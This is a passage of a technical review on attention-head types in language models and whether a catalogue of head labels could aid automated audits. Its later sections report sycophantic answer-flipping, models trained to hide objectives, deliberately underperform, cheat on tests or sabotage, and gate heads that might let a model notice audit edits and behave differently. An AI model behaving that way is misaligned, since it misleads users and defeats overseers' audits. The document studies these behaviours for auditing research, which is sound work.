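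*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) found the same split between layers 3 and 4 for heads that help the 14M model interpret ambiguous words, such as *lamb* in "marinated lamb". Some of these may be the same heads, since the helpful word comes right before the ambiguous one. The most important head could also change during a single run. In the default model, removing L3H1 did more harm than removing L3H2 early in training, but less harm later.

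Induction heads seem to emerge at about as consistent a point in training as previous-token heads. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained six configurations from three seeds each and found little variation in when the heads emerged. The number of heads is less predictable. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trained their 16-head model three more times. All four runs had one current-token head, but two runs had two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while the other two had one of each. The induction heads were always in the second layer but had different indices, with L1H0 in one new run, L1H6 in another, and L1H1 and L1H3 in the third.

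Models that generate video show a similar pattern. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) compared the specialised heads from two training runs of a 760M-parameter model and found five with the same layer and head number in both, when chance would give fewer than one. But all five were in the first layer, where each run had many specialised heads, and the overlap within that layer was no greater than chance.

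There is good evidence that previous-token and induction heads recur across seeds, form at a predictable time and sit in roughly the same part of the model. For name movers and other types that serve a more demanding task, even whether the type appears in a small model may depend on the seed. In both cases, the specific heads that play the role change from seed to seed. An auditor can use a catalogue entry made for one seed to choose a test and a range of layers to search in another, but has to rerun the test to find the head numbers.

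PolyPythias would allow a much stronger check of whether head types recur across seeds than anyone has yet made. Trott labelled heads in many seeds without ablating them, Xu ablated heads in retrained models that had learned an artificial task, and Baherwani and colleagues patched attention without assigning types. Researchers could apply one fixed definition of each type to all ten PolyPythias seeds, and the definition could cover what the heads write and what the model loses without them. This would show how many types recur in more than their attention patterns.

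## Head types in other architectures and in audio models

Retraining a model from a new seed leaves its design unchanged, but many newer models alter the attention mechanism. A head type that also appears in those models is more likely to be general. This holds only if the models learned the head type separately, because a model built from another model's weights may have inherited that model's heads.

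### What counts as a head

Most current models use **grouped-query attention**, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Each query head still has its own query and output weights, and therefore its own QK and OV matrices, so all the published scores still apply. But changing the stored keys and values affects every query head that shares them. The models in *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* have eight query heads and two key-value heads per layer, so "masking a head" in them restricts what four query heads can read.

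**Sliding-window attention** limits a head to the most recent tokens. The scores are computed as before, but a head can fail a test just because the target lies outside its window. The prefix-matching test with 50 repeated tokens requires a head to look back 49 positions, so any head whose window covers fewer than 50 tokens scores zero.

**Linear attention** and **state-space** layers change more, because they don't store earlier tokens separately. Each head instead keeps a state of fixed size. In the simplest version, with $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ for the query, key and value at position $t$, the state $S_t$ and the output $y_t$ are

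$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t^{\top} q_t = \sum_{j \le t} (q_t \cdot k_j)\, v_j.$$

The sum on the right resembles attention, so one can calculate an attention-like pattern for such a head. But its weights can be negative and don't have to add up to 1, so a rule such as "more than 30% on the first token" loses its meaning. Hybrid models combine these layers with ordinary attention layers. (Mixture-of-experts models such as OLMoE keep ordinary heads, which is why Xu could score them in the usual way.)

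**Looped models** run the same block of layers several times for each token. A head has one set of weights but a different attention pattern at each iteration. It therefore has a single weight-based score, but researchers need to specify the iteration when they score it by attention or ablation.

### Induction without a previous-token head

Looking for induction in state-space models requires a substitute for the prefix-matching score. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compares the states of Mamba, a state-space model, at matching positions in repeated text and finds them very similar. This is weak evidence of induction, since the states may be similar just because the model has read the same token at both positions, whether or not it can predict the next one.

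Studies of the mechanism are more convincing. *Towards Universality* (2024) found that Mamba uses a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, in place of a previous-token head. Mamba's state stores the combined information, and the model retrieves it at a later token. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) also concludes that Mamba performs induction, and that it does so within a single layer. A transformer stores information about the first token of a pair at the position of the second, but only one of the Mamba models in that study did so. The Mamba models usually combined information about both tokens at the position after the pair. *Towards Universality* describes a similar one-token delay but has no explanation for it.

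Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, tested the mechanism in hybrids with 79 million and 318 million parameters, training each size from three seeds. Their example is a text that contains *Anna Oslo* and later *Anna* again. Information about *Anna* reached the position of *Oslo* mainly through the recurrent or sliding-window layers, and the next full-attention layer did the matching and copying.

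To test this causally, they disrupted the information about the preceding word, then restored only the attention layer's key at the position of the word to be retrieved. In the smaller recurrent hybrid, the disruption reduced the model's preference for the right word by 2.71 logits, and restoring the key recovered 99% of that loss. Recovery was about 100% in the sliding-window hybrids, 98% in Qwen3.5-4B and 83% in the larger recurrent hybrid. Restoring the value, the query or keys elsewhere recovered much less.

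This is good evidence that the algorithm recurs independently, because the researchers trained several of these models from scratch with different designs. However, the pair of attention heads that performs it in a transformer does not recur, so an auditor who searched only the full-attention layers for previous-token heads could miss half of the mechanism.

A hybrid can also recall well without this induction circuit, so good recall doesn't show that the circuit is present. In a small model whose recurrent state retained information more strongly, Cheng and colleagues found that the recurrent layer mostly supplied the answer directly. Recall was high even though little information about the preceding word reached the attention layer. When retention was intermediate, only some training runs had formed the full circuit by the end.

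### Retrieval heads in hybrids

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off all attention in three hybrid models (Jamba and two sizes of RecurrentGemma). Accuracy on the needle-in-a-haystack task fell to zero, and repeating the text and question didn't help. In the smaller RecurrentGemma, hiding only the needle from attention while the model answered cut accuracy from 50.3% to 3.7%, while hiding everything except the needle raised it to 85.7%.

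Their experiment shows that attention is necessary for retrieval, but it doesn't support their conclusion that state-space layers contribute nothing. The recurrent layers could still prepare the keys that attention needs, as they did in the hybrids Cheng and colleagues studied, and the experiment could not detect this contribution once attention was off.

Michalak and Abreu also report that Jamba retrieved almost perfectly with about 15% of its attention heads, though they also mention a sharp drop at a slightly higher share. They kept the heads with the lowest entropy, which concentrate their attention on few tokens. An attention sink easily passes this test, which may be why the reduced model did slightly worse on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, than a model with no attention.

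Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) used tests of individual heads to design a hybrid in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*. They ablated each head of Llama-3.2-1B on a task of looking up values by their keys, kept the heads that mattered most, and replaced the others with state-space heads. They then trained the new model to imitate the original. With no attention heads, the new model reached 49% of the original's average score on retrieval-heavy tasks. With ten of the 512 heads kept, it reached 95%. On tasks that mainly require knowledge, it matched the original even without attention.

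They explain retrieval through two roles. In a line such as "scallops:50", a **gather head** moves the information into the line break at the end. An **aggregate head** then attends to the line breaks, finds the one that matches the question and extracts the value. The needle score would miss this aggregate head, because the line break isn't the token the model is writing.

In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a similar hybrid from Qwen3-1.7B. They scored its 448 heads by patching in outputs from a prompt with a different answer. They called a head "critical" if this shifted the model's preference by at least 1% of the full difference between the two prompts, either directly or through later heads. Only 29 heads (6.5%) were critical for retrieval, and they were scattered across layers. Ranking the heads with six examples gave nearly the same order as ranking them with 32 (rank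 correlation 0.92).

They then kept full attention for 25% of heads and converted the rest to Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that can also erase old information. The table shows retrieval accuracy, in per cent, for different ways of choosing the 25%.

| Heads that keep full attention | One key, 16,000–32,000 tokens | One key, 64,000–256,000 tokens | Several keys, 64,000–256,000 tokens |
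|---|---|---|---|
| Same positions in every layer | 85.6 | 62.6 | 13.7 |
| Random within each layer | 87.1 | 65.3 | 17.4 |
| Random across the model | 59.4 | 33.0 | 5.3 |
| Highest scores within each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 | 16.0 |
| Highest scores across the model | 98.7 | 81.7 | 25.9 |

Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the head is the right unit for mixing the two kinds of attention. But on the longest texts, choosing the best heads within each layer was no better than choosing at random. Selection helped only when the number of heads could also vary between layers, so part of the gain may come from choosing the right layers rather than the right heads. The five strategies don't include a random selection with the same number of heads per layer as the winning one, which would settle this.

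The 29 critical heads are also probably not enough. When the researchers kept full attention in only 10% of heads, or about 45, accuracy with one key on the longest texts fell from 81.7% to 60.6%. Their ranking also reflects general ability, though, so the 45 may not include all 29. The heads that kept full attention no longer used rotary position encoding, so retrieval doesn't always require the slowly rotating dimensions that mattered in Bayram's experiments.

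Both of these hybrids started from a transformer's weights, so they inherited their retrieval heads. They show that a few heads are hard to replace with linear attention, but not that a hybrid trained from scratch would develop the same heads.

### Do heads change roles in a loop?

In a looped model, a head could attend to the previous token at the first iteration and to a distant fact at the third. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, called this multiplexing and looked for it in eight models from four families. If it were common, a catalogue would need to label each head separately at every iteration.

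They described each head at each iteration with a "fingerprint" of eight numbers:

- its attention to the current token, the first token and the previous token;
- its average distance from the tokens it attends to;
- how evenly it spreads its attention, measured by entropy and by how many tokens receive 90% of it;
- how much goes to the latest five tokens and to the more recent half of the text.

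They then divided the distance a head's fingerprint moved between iterations by the distance between different heads' fingerprints. A ratio near 0 means the head keeps its role, and a ratio near 1 means it has no stable identity. The ratios ranged from 0.02 in Rec-OLMo to 0.44 in Ouro-1.4B. Much of the movement in Ouro-1.4B was shared by nearly all heads, mainly a jump in attention to the first token after the first iteration. Without this shared change, its ratio fell to 0.24. The researchers conclude that none of the models multiplexes, although an earlier study had found multiplexing in looped vision transformers.

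The result covers only the last layer of each loop. The eight numbers overlap so much that they amount to about two independent measurements. They describe where a head attends and how widely, but not the content it responds to or what it writes. A head that retrieved a name at one iteration and a date at the next could keep the same fingerprint.

Another of their experiments, in which the prompts stated the answer before asking the question, suggests that something like this may happen. In Ouro-1.4B, the same layer's average attention to the answer rose 16-fold within two iterations, to about twice what evenly spread attention would give. For these models, a catalogue may need only one label for a positional head, but it should record a retrieval score for each iteration.

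### Heads that audio models inherit

Developers often build audio models by connecting a speech encoder to an existing text model. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) tested whether such models use heads that the text model already had to follow speakers. Three audio models were given recordings of six people speaking in turn and had to describe what one of the speakers talked about. They described the right speaker's topic in only 6% to 16% of trials, no better than guessing.

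Das chose 100 heads in each model, added a constant to their attention scores for the target speaker's segment, and subtracted it from their scores for the other five. The models then described the target speaker in 90.7% to 99.0% of trials. Das also gave a text-only model a written version of the task, picked its top 100 heads, and edited the heads with the same layer and head numbers in the audio model.

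| Audio model | Text model used for comparison | Top-100 heads shared by audio and text (chance) | Success with heads chosen on text | Success with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a relative | 66 (24.5) | 95.0% | 12.5% |
| Ultravox | Llama-3.1-8B, built in unchanged | 71 (19.9) | 85.0% | 45.0% |
| SALMONN | Vicuna-13B, slightly adapted | 74 (19.5) | 80.8% | 15.0% |

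Each random result comes from a single draw, and Das shows that single draws are unreliable. Ten random sets of 100 heads in Ultravox, matched by layer, had success rates from 0.7% to 66.3%. The 85.0% success rate is still higher than all ten.

Ancestry is the obvious explanation for the overlap in Ultravox and SALMONN, since each audio model contains the text model. Das suggests the Qwen result is consistent with a head's position mattering more than its weights. But separately trained models should share head numbers only by chance, so the large overlap suggests that the two Qwen models have a common ancestor. The experiment supports reusing a catalogue for a model's descendants, but provides no evidence that unrelated models develop these heads.

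It also shows what the heads can be made to do, which may differ from what they normally do. The unedited models fail at the task. In Ultravox, with an edit just strong enough to reach full effect, only 17% of the attention the target gained came from the other speakers. The rest came from the prompt and the attention sink.

The choice of heads also depends on the score. Let $A_{s,r}$ be the share of a head's attention on segment $r$ when the question is about segment $s$. Das compared two rankings:

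$$\text{mass} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{s} A_{s,s}, \qquad \text{selectivity} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{s} \frac{A_{s,s}}{\sum_{r} A_{s,r}}.$$

Suppose one head always puts 0.30 of its attention on the right segment and 0.10 on each of the other five, while another puts 0.05 on the right segment and 0.002 on each of the others. The first has the higher mass (0.30 against 0.05), but the second has the higher selectivity (0.83 against 0.38).

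The top 100 heads ranked by selectivity and the top 100 ranked by mass had 69 heads in common in Qwen2-Audio, 37 in SALMONN and 4 in Ultravox. Noise can't explain the Ultravox result, because 94 of its top 100 heads by selectivity were the same on new recordings. Editing the heads chosen by selectivity redirected Ultravox in 99.0% of trials, while editing those chosen by mass redirected it in 1.7%. With the mass heads, 69.7% of the descriptions matched no speaker. But the mass heads are about 17 layers earlier than the selectivity heads, and Das had no random control at that depth, so the failure could come from editing early layers.

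As with retrieval heads, the choice of heads within the list matters less. In Ultravox, the 71 heads shared with the text model gave a success rate of 95.0%, while 71 heads drawn at random from the same selectivity list averaged 91.7%.

### Induction heads that read speech

*Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (Fedorchenko and Alumäe, 2026) uses a standard head type to study inheritance. The SLAM-ASR design keeps the speech encoder and the language model frozen and trains only a small network that converts the encoder's output into input vectors for the language model.

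The paper's hypothesis is that the language model treats the speech as the first copy of a repeated text and its own transcript as the second. If so, after the model writes a word, an induction head would attend to the sound of the next word. The paper tests this by blocking attention to the speech in the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on random text. The table shows the word error rate in per cent, with ranges over three training runs of the connecting network.

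| Language model | No heads blocked | Ten induction heads blocked | Ten random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.3–3.6 | 7.1–8.3 | 3.3–3.6 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.8–4.0 | 23.2–53.5 | 4.0–4.2 |
| Ministral 3-3B | 3.0–3.4 | 3.9–5.5 | 3.1–3.4 |

The figures for random heads are averages over ten sets of heads from the same layers. The much larger effect in Gemma may come partly from its smaller number of heads, since ten heads are about 5% of its total but under 2% of the total in each of the other two models. Ministral still transcribed most words correctly, so it must have other ways of processing the speech.

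Each model inherits its heads from a language model by design. But three different companies trained those language models, and in each one a test on random text identified heads that the model also needs for speech. The result is therefore better evidence for a general head type than the speaker experiment, which compared only related models.

Fedorchenko and Alumäe also found that single-head tests can be misleading under grouped-query attention. In layer 8 of the Llama model, L8H6 and L8H8 share keys and values but write in nearly opposite directions, so each cancels part of the other's output. Blocking only L8H8 raised the error rate to 45–56%, while blocking both raised it to 3.8–7.2%. An automated catalogue that tested heads one at a time would list L8H8 as essential to speech recognition, even though most of the added errors occur because L8H6's output is no longer cancelled.

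### Universal heads

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports a few "universal heads" that matter for many tasks. They appeared in the first two layers of all three Llama models studied and in the first layer of two of the three Qwen models. The table shows how zeroing one head changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and head | Mathematics | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General benchmarks |
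|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, L1H29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, L0H31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, L1H29 | −41.4 | −31.6 | −8.4 | −23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, L0H3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | +21.3 | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, L0H27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |

"Universal" overstates these results, since swearing and rhyming often survived or improved, and removing the Qwen heads had little effect on general benchmarks. Without L1H29, Llama-3.1-8B repeated sentences and answered every problem in one programming set with the same prime-testing function. This looks more like general damage than the loss of a skill. L0H31 attends mostly to the first token, and the researchers suggest that it may help later heads form attention sinks. They did not establish what the other universal heads do, so the category currently groups heads by the damage their removal causes,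 without identifying a shared function.

The three Llama models are also closer to one observation than to three, because Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning Llama-3.1-8B. L1H29 and L1H31 are universal heads in both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, which would be surprising if the models were unrelated. The Qwen heads are better evidence that such heads recur, but researchers would first have to show that they do the same thing as the Llama heads.

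## Could a shared catalogue of heads support automated audits?

Nobody has yet built a catalogue of heads that an automated audit could use. The nearest thing is a survey, *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, in which Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) gathered about 40 named types from earlier papers and sorted them into four stages based on research into how people solve problems.

| Stage | What the heads do | Examples |
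|---|---|---|
| Knowledge recalling | bring in knowledge stored in the weights | memory heads; negative heads, which lean towards "no" on yes–no questions |
| In-context identification | find structure, grammar and meaning in the prompt | previous-token, syntactic, retrieval and name-mover heads |
| Latent reasoning | combine the information | induction, function-vector, successor and inhibition heads |
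| Expression preparation | turn the result into an answer | amplification heads; coherence heads, which keep the answer in the user's language |

The survey is a useful index. A diagram marks the model families in which researchers found each type, and Zheng and colleagues keep their reference list on GitHub. But nobody could label the heads of a new model from the survey alone. For nine types, it gives the input, the output and a rough depth such as "middle" or "deep". It gives scoring formulas for only two, retrieval heads and negative heads. The negative attention score is

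$$\text{NAS} = \sum_i \left(a_{i,\text{yes}} + a_{i,\text{no}}\right)\,\log\frac{a_{i,\text{no}}}{a_{i,\text{yes}}},$$

where $a_{i,\text{yes}}$ and $a_{i,\text{no}}$ are the head's attention from position $i$ to the words *Yes* and *No* in the prompt. A position that gives 0.3 to *No* and 0.1 to *Yes* adds $0.4 \times \ln 3 \approx 0.44$ to the score. Zheng and colleagues give no cut-off above which a head counts as negative, and no error rate for any type.

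Without tests, people can apply a label to tasks or models where nobody has found that type of head. Zheng and colleagues' walkthrough of the indirect-object task in GPT-2 includes subject, relation and amplification heads. None of these is among the seven classes in the original circuit, and amplification heads come from work on multiple-choice questions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their stages may overlap, and that researchers have studied many types in only a few models, so a type's function may differ in others.

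### How an audit would use a catalogue

With a proper catalogue, an audit could work like this:

1. Score every head in the new model with the catalogue's tests and assign labels.
2. Compare the results with the previous version of the model, or with related models.
3. Flag departures, such as a type that has become much stronger or a head that has changed its role.
4. Intervene on the flagged heads, with matched-random heads as a control, to find out whether they affect the model's behaviour.

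This procedure needs known error rates because most head types are rare. Suppose 7 of a model's 1,024 heads perform some function, and a test detects 90% of them but also mislabels 5% of the other heads. It would label about 6 heads correctly and 51 wrongly, so about one label in nine would be right.

Comparing versions of a model adds more false alarms. In the Pythia models discussed earlier, 13% to 23% of heads changed label when researchers only drew new random words. At that rate, a comparison of two identical versions of a model with 1,024 heads would show 130 to 240 heads as changed.

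Three studies from 2026 labelled heads that affect behaviour an auditor might care about, so they give some idea of how well the procedure might work.

### Opinion heads

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the heads that make a model abandon a right answer when the user states a wrong one. They gave multiple-choice science questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B. They analysed only questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after an opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)". A wrong opinion could flip Llama's answers to about a third of the questions that it reliably answered correctly on its own.

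Chen and colleagues needed to separate heads that carry the opinion from heads that fetch whatever answer the model is about to give. They wrote a third version of each question, with no opinion, in which the right option and a wrong one swap letters. The model's answer changes here too, but legitimately, because the correct letter has changed. They then patched each head's output at the last token from the plain prompt into the opinion version and the swapped version. Patching a head that fetches answers should affect the model's answer in both versions, while patching a head that carries the opinion should affect it only in the opinion version.

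A head's effects in the two versions were closely correlated from layer 17 of Llama onwards ($r = 0.85$) but only weakly correlated in earlier layers ($r = 0.26$), where a few heads mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. Chen and colleagues call the ten strongest of these **opinion heads**. Patching the top four together reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Zeroing a single opinion head restored the right answer in up to 44% of cases and lowered accuracy on plain prompts by at most 6 percentage points. The signal was spread over more heads in Mistral and Gemma.

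The patching results are strong causal evidence. The ablation result would be stronger with a control that removes random heads from the same layers.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the patching in Llama with other kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Correlation with effects in the original test | Top-ten heads in common |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia question with no answer options | 0.85 | 8 |
| Opinion stated after the model has answered | 0.73 | 8 |
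| Opinion that describes the answer in other words | 0.86 | 8 |
| "Are you sure?", with no alternative answer | 0.27 | 4 |

Two lists of ten heads that share eight have a Jaccard overlap of 0.67, far higher than most overlaps between retrieval-head lists. But Chen and colleagues used one test on different texts, while the retrieval studies compared different tests. A second kind of test might still pick out other heads.

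The last row of the table matters most for an audit. When the user only expresses doubt, several of the heads involved encode the model's original right answer, apparently to suppress it. Llama gave in to this doubt on 38.6% of questions, so an audit that measured only opinion heads would miss a common form of sycophancy.

A vocabulary-based test would probably miss opinion heads. Chen and colleagues found that patching an opinion head's output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the original question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as patching an answer-fetching head's output did. Opinion heads therefore seem to carry a pointer, such as "the option that the user named", which later heads have to resolve into an answer. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small send a similar signal.

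### Are opinion heads just induction heads?

An induction head could produce the same results by copying the letter the user mentioned. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues computed prefix-matching and copying scores for all 1,024 heads in Llama, and counted a head as an induction head if it scored above the 95th percentile on both. Seven heads passed, and none was an opinion head.

This rule is a loose definition of an induction head. If the two scores were unrelated, it would still pass

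$$1{,}024 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 \approx 2.6$$

heads by chance, compared with the 7 found. Some of the seven may not be induction heads, and true induction heads may have missed one of the cut-offs. The conclusion about opinion heads doesn't depend on the exact cut-off, though, because all ten have copying scores close to zero. They also work when the opinion shares no words with the answer.

The check covers only one known type, so opinion heads might still overlap with function-vector heads or concept induction heads, which also carry something more abstract than a token. A catalogue of agreed tests could make it routine to check a proposed new type against all the existing ones.

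### What training did to the opinion heads

Chen and colleagues also compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after its training as a chat assistant. Because the second version was trained from the first, their heads can be matched by number. Seven of the ten opinion heads and nine of the ten answer-fetching heads were the same in both.

The answer-fetching heads had almost the same average effect before and after training (0.117 and 0.118), but the average effect of the opinion heads more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116 in the chat model. The two models needed different prompt formats, which may explain part of the increase. But a change of format might also have altered the effect of the answer-fetching heads, and it didn't. This is the best example so far of the comparison an audit would make, because it identified a function that training had strengthened and that has an obvious link to an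 unwanted behaviour.

### Gate heads

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can report a change to their own activations. They showed a model ten words and, in some trials, added a vector for an unrelated concept to the activations at one of the words, without changing the text. The model had to give the position of the word whose activations had been changed, or answer "none".

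Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, while guessing would be right 10% of the time. Zou and colleagues had selected the concepts that worked best, so these rates don't apply to concepts in general. Random vectors of the same size rarely led to a right answer, so the models weren't reacting to just any disturbance.

Two groups of heads affect the report. One or two **router heads** in a single later layer help select the position. **Gate heads** in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a position at all. To find the gate heads, Zou and colleagues trained two masks, each selecting exactly 32 heads. They trained one to create reports when nothing had changed, by patching in outputs from a run with an added vector. They trained the other to suppress reports after a real change, by patching in outputs from a normal run.

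| Model | "None" answers after a real change, before → after patching | Position reports with no change, before → after patching | Heads on both lists of 32 (expected by chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% → 81.5% | 10.6% → 41.8% | 18 (5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% → 60.7% | 37.2% → 69.3% | 16 (8) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% → 80.7% | 12.2% → 62.6% | 18 (8) |

The effects were large in all three models. On validation data, they were larger than those of ten random sets of 32 heads from the same layers. Zou and colleagues selected the heads using digits as position labels, and the same heads worked when the labels were letters or number words.

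Zou and colleagues found the same split in roles when they patched both groups at once. They took the gate heads' outputs from a run with the vector at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with the vector at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials, and the position from the gate heads' run in only 3% to 5%.

The lists of individual gate heads are much less certain. In each model, only about half of the heads on one list are also on the other (a Jaccard overlap of 0.33 to 0.39). Some difference is reasonable, because the heads that suffice to create a report needn't be the ones that a report depends on. Retraining each mask from a new seed would show how much of the difference is noise. The list size of 32 is also a choice. It is the smallest size tested at which the selected heads clearly beat random ones in every model. A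 catalogue could therefore apply the label "gate heads" to the group and record the group's measured effect, but it shouldn't present each of the 32 as an established gate head.

Zou and colleagues suggest monitoring gate heads to check whether a model has detected an edit to its activations. This could help auditors, who often make such edits, because a model that detects one might behave differently. But the experimenters told the model in the prompt that a researcher might interfere. It isn't known whether the same heads respond without such a prompt.

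### Toxicity heads

In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) labelled heads by the words their outputs seem to promote. They trained "lenses", small add-ons that translate a model's internal activations into predictions over its vocabulary. Using 200 toxic prompts, they counted how many of each head's top 50 decoded words were on a list of toxic words.

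In Llama-3-8B, the top five heads accounted for 35% of all the toxic words, and one head, L23H24, accounted for 12%. L23H24 ranked first in all nine combinations of three lens types and three training seeds. Removing the 15 highest-ranked heads lowered the toxicity of the model's text by 16.7%, while removing random heads raised it slightly.

But this result depended on which lens had ranked the heads:

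| Source of the 15 heads removed | Change in toxicity, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|
| Recommended lens | −16.7% |
| Cheaper version of that lens | +0.4% |
| Full-size lens | −0.8% |
| No trained lens (the model's own unembedding matrix) | −7.3% |
| Random heads | +5.2% |

All four rankings put L23H24 first, and the other three each share three of their top five heads with the recommended lens's ranking. Evidently, rankings can agree on the top heads even when removing the heads they list has different effects. Each figure for a lens comes from a single run, and Pettyjohn and colleagues consider differences of a few points to be noise.

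In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the top five heads held only 10% of the signal. Removing the flagged heads reduced toxicity by 4.1%, compared with 0.5% for random heads, but with only 40 prompts this gap could easily be noise. Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude that removing the flagged heads was no more effective than removing random ones, and suggest that the signal was spread too thinly for the method to work. The test also removed only 15 of the model's 5,120 heads, or 0.3%, compared with 1.5% in the smaller model. Removing about 75 heads would be a fairer test because it would roughly match that share.

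A catalogue that covers only heads may leave out more effective places to intervene. Pettyjohn and colleagues also tried subtracting a "toxic" direction at other places in the 8B model. The MLP outputs showed the weakest toxic signal, but editing them reduced toxicity by 34%, about three times as much as editing attention heads. An auditor who ranked components by toxic signal would therefore have checked the MLP outputs last. The best place to edit also differed between models. In GPT-2 it was the input to the attention layers, where the edit had almost no effect in Llama.

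### Which tools have auditing experiments used?

To test auditing methods, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and see whether investigators can find it. In a 2025 experiment, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which investigators couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed from the models' text alone.

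AuditBench itself is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or agreeing with users who are wrong. They also trained the models not to confess. (For a blind auditing game in 2026, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work, but did not train them to conceal this.) An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

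Five of the twelve tools looked inside the model:

- two kinds of steering vector, which push the model's activations in a chosen direction;
- sparse autoencoders;
- the logit lens, which turns activations into words with the model's own unembedding matrix;
- activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations.

None of these tools used labels for attention heads, and neither did the natural-language autoencoders that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, so we have no direct evidence on whether head labels help an audit.

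The results for the other internal tools suggest that the standard to beat is high. With only a chat interface, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which didn't look inside the model, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. One kind of steering vector, meant to make the model more honest, reduced the overall rate to 22.3% because it led models to admit to faults they didn't have.

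Agents often had useful evidence but still didn't reach the right answer. For one model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about the format of test inputs, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues found that raw output from internal tools was too long and noisy for agents and needed several stages of filtering. A table of labels for 5,120 heads would have the same problem.

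Head labels may also be the wrong kind of information for finding many hidden behaviours, because most head types don't describe the content a head carries. A model that secretly favours one country probably uses much the same induction and retrieval heads as one that doesn't, but with different content. Sparse autoencoders can pick up content. For one model with a bias against AI regulation, they showed the agent features about regulation and government, which helped it discover the bias in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone.

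### Arguments for and against a catalogue

The most practical argument for a catalogue is that screening takes little computing time. Once Pettyjohn and colleagues had trained their lenses, checking 192 places in Llama-3-8B and running 24 sets of ablations took less than ten minutes on one computing node. Most of the effort would go into following up false alarms, which is another reason to measure error rates first.

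A shared catalogue would probably be most useful for comparing versions of the same model. This avoids having to match heads between unrelated models, and the doubled effect of the opinion heads shows that such a comparison can find something relevant. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a study in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and inferred the subject of the new training much better than by prompting.

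A shared vocabulary would help researchers connect their results. Chen and colleagues and Zou and colleagues both studied the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Opinions begin to take effect at around layer 12, and the model fetches its answer from layer 17. The gate heads are in layers 13 to 16, and the router head is L17H24. The two studies may have found parts of one mechanism, in which middle layers register that something is relevant and layer 17 selects an answer. Zou and colleagues list their heads by number, while Chen and colleagues mark theirs on a heat map, so comparing them takes extra work. Any overlap would also need careful interpretation, because the two gate lists together include 48 of the 128 heads in those four layers, so a head picked there at random would have a 38% chance of being a gate head.

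The main argument against a catalogue is that it would give false reassurance about whatever it leaves out. For example, the best place to reduce toxicity was outside the attention heads, and a catalogue that covered only stated opinions would miss the heads that respond to "Are you sure?" Many heads also have several roles, so a head with a familiar label can have a function that the label doesn't describe. An audit that finds every head behaving as expected shows only that the model passed the tests in the catalogue.

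Individual labels also vary with the test, the text and the training seed, so a catalogue can't simply list head numbers for auditors to look up.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). Head tests require access to a model's weights or internal activations, so auditors could use a catalogue of heads only if developers gave them that access or ran the tests for them.

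### What each entry should contain

An entry needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the labelling and judge how far to trust it. The last column shows an example entry for opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | what the head does, and what would rule a head out | carries a stated opinion to the last token before the model fetches its answer |
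| Test | the exact score, prompts, text length and code | patch the head's output from a prompt without an opinion into one with an opinion |
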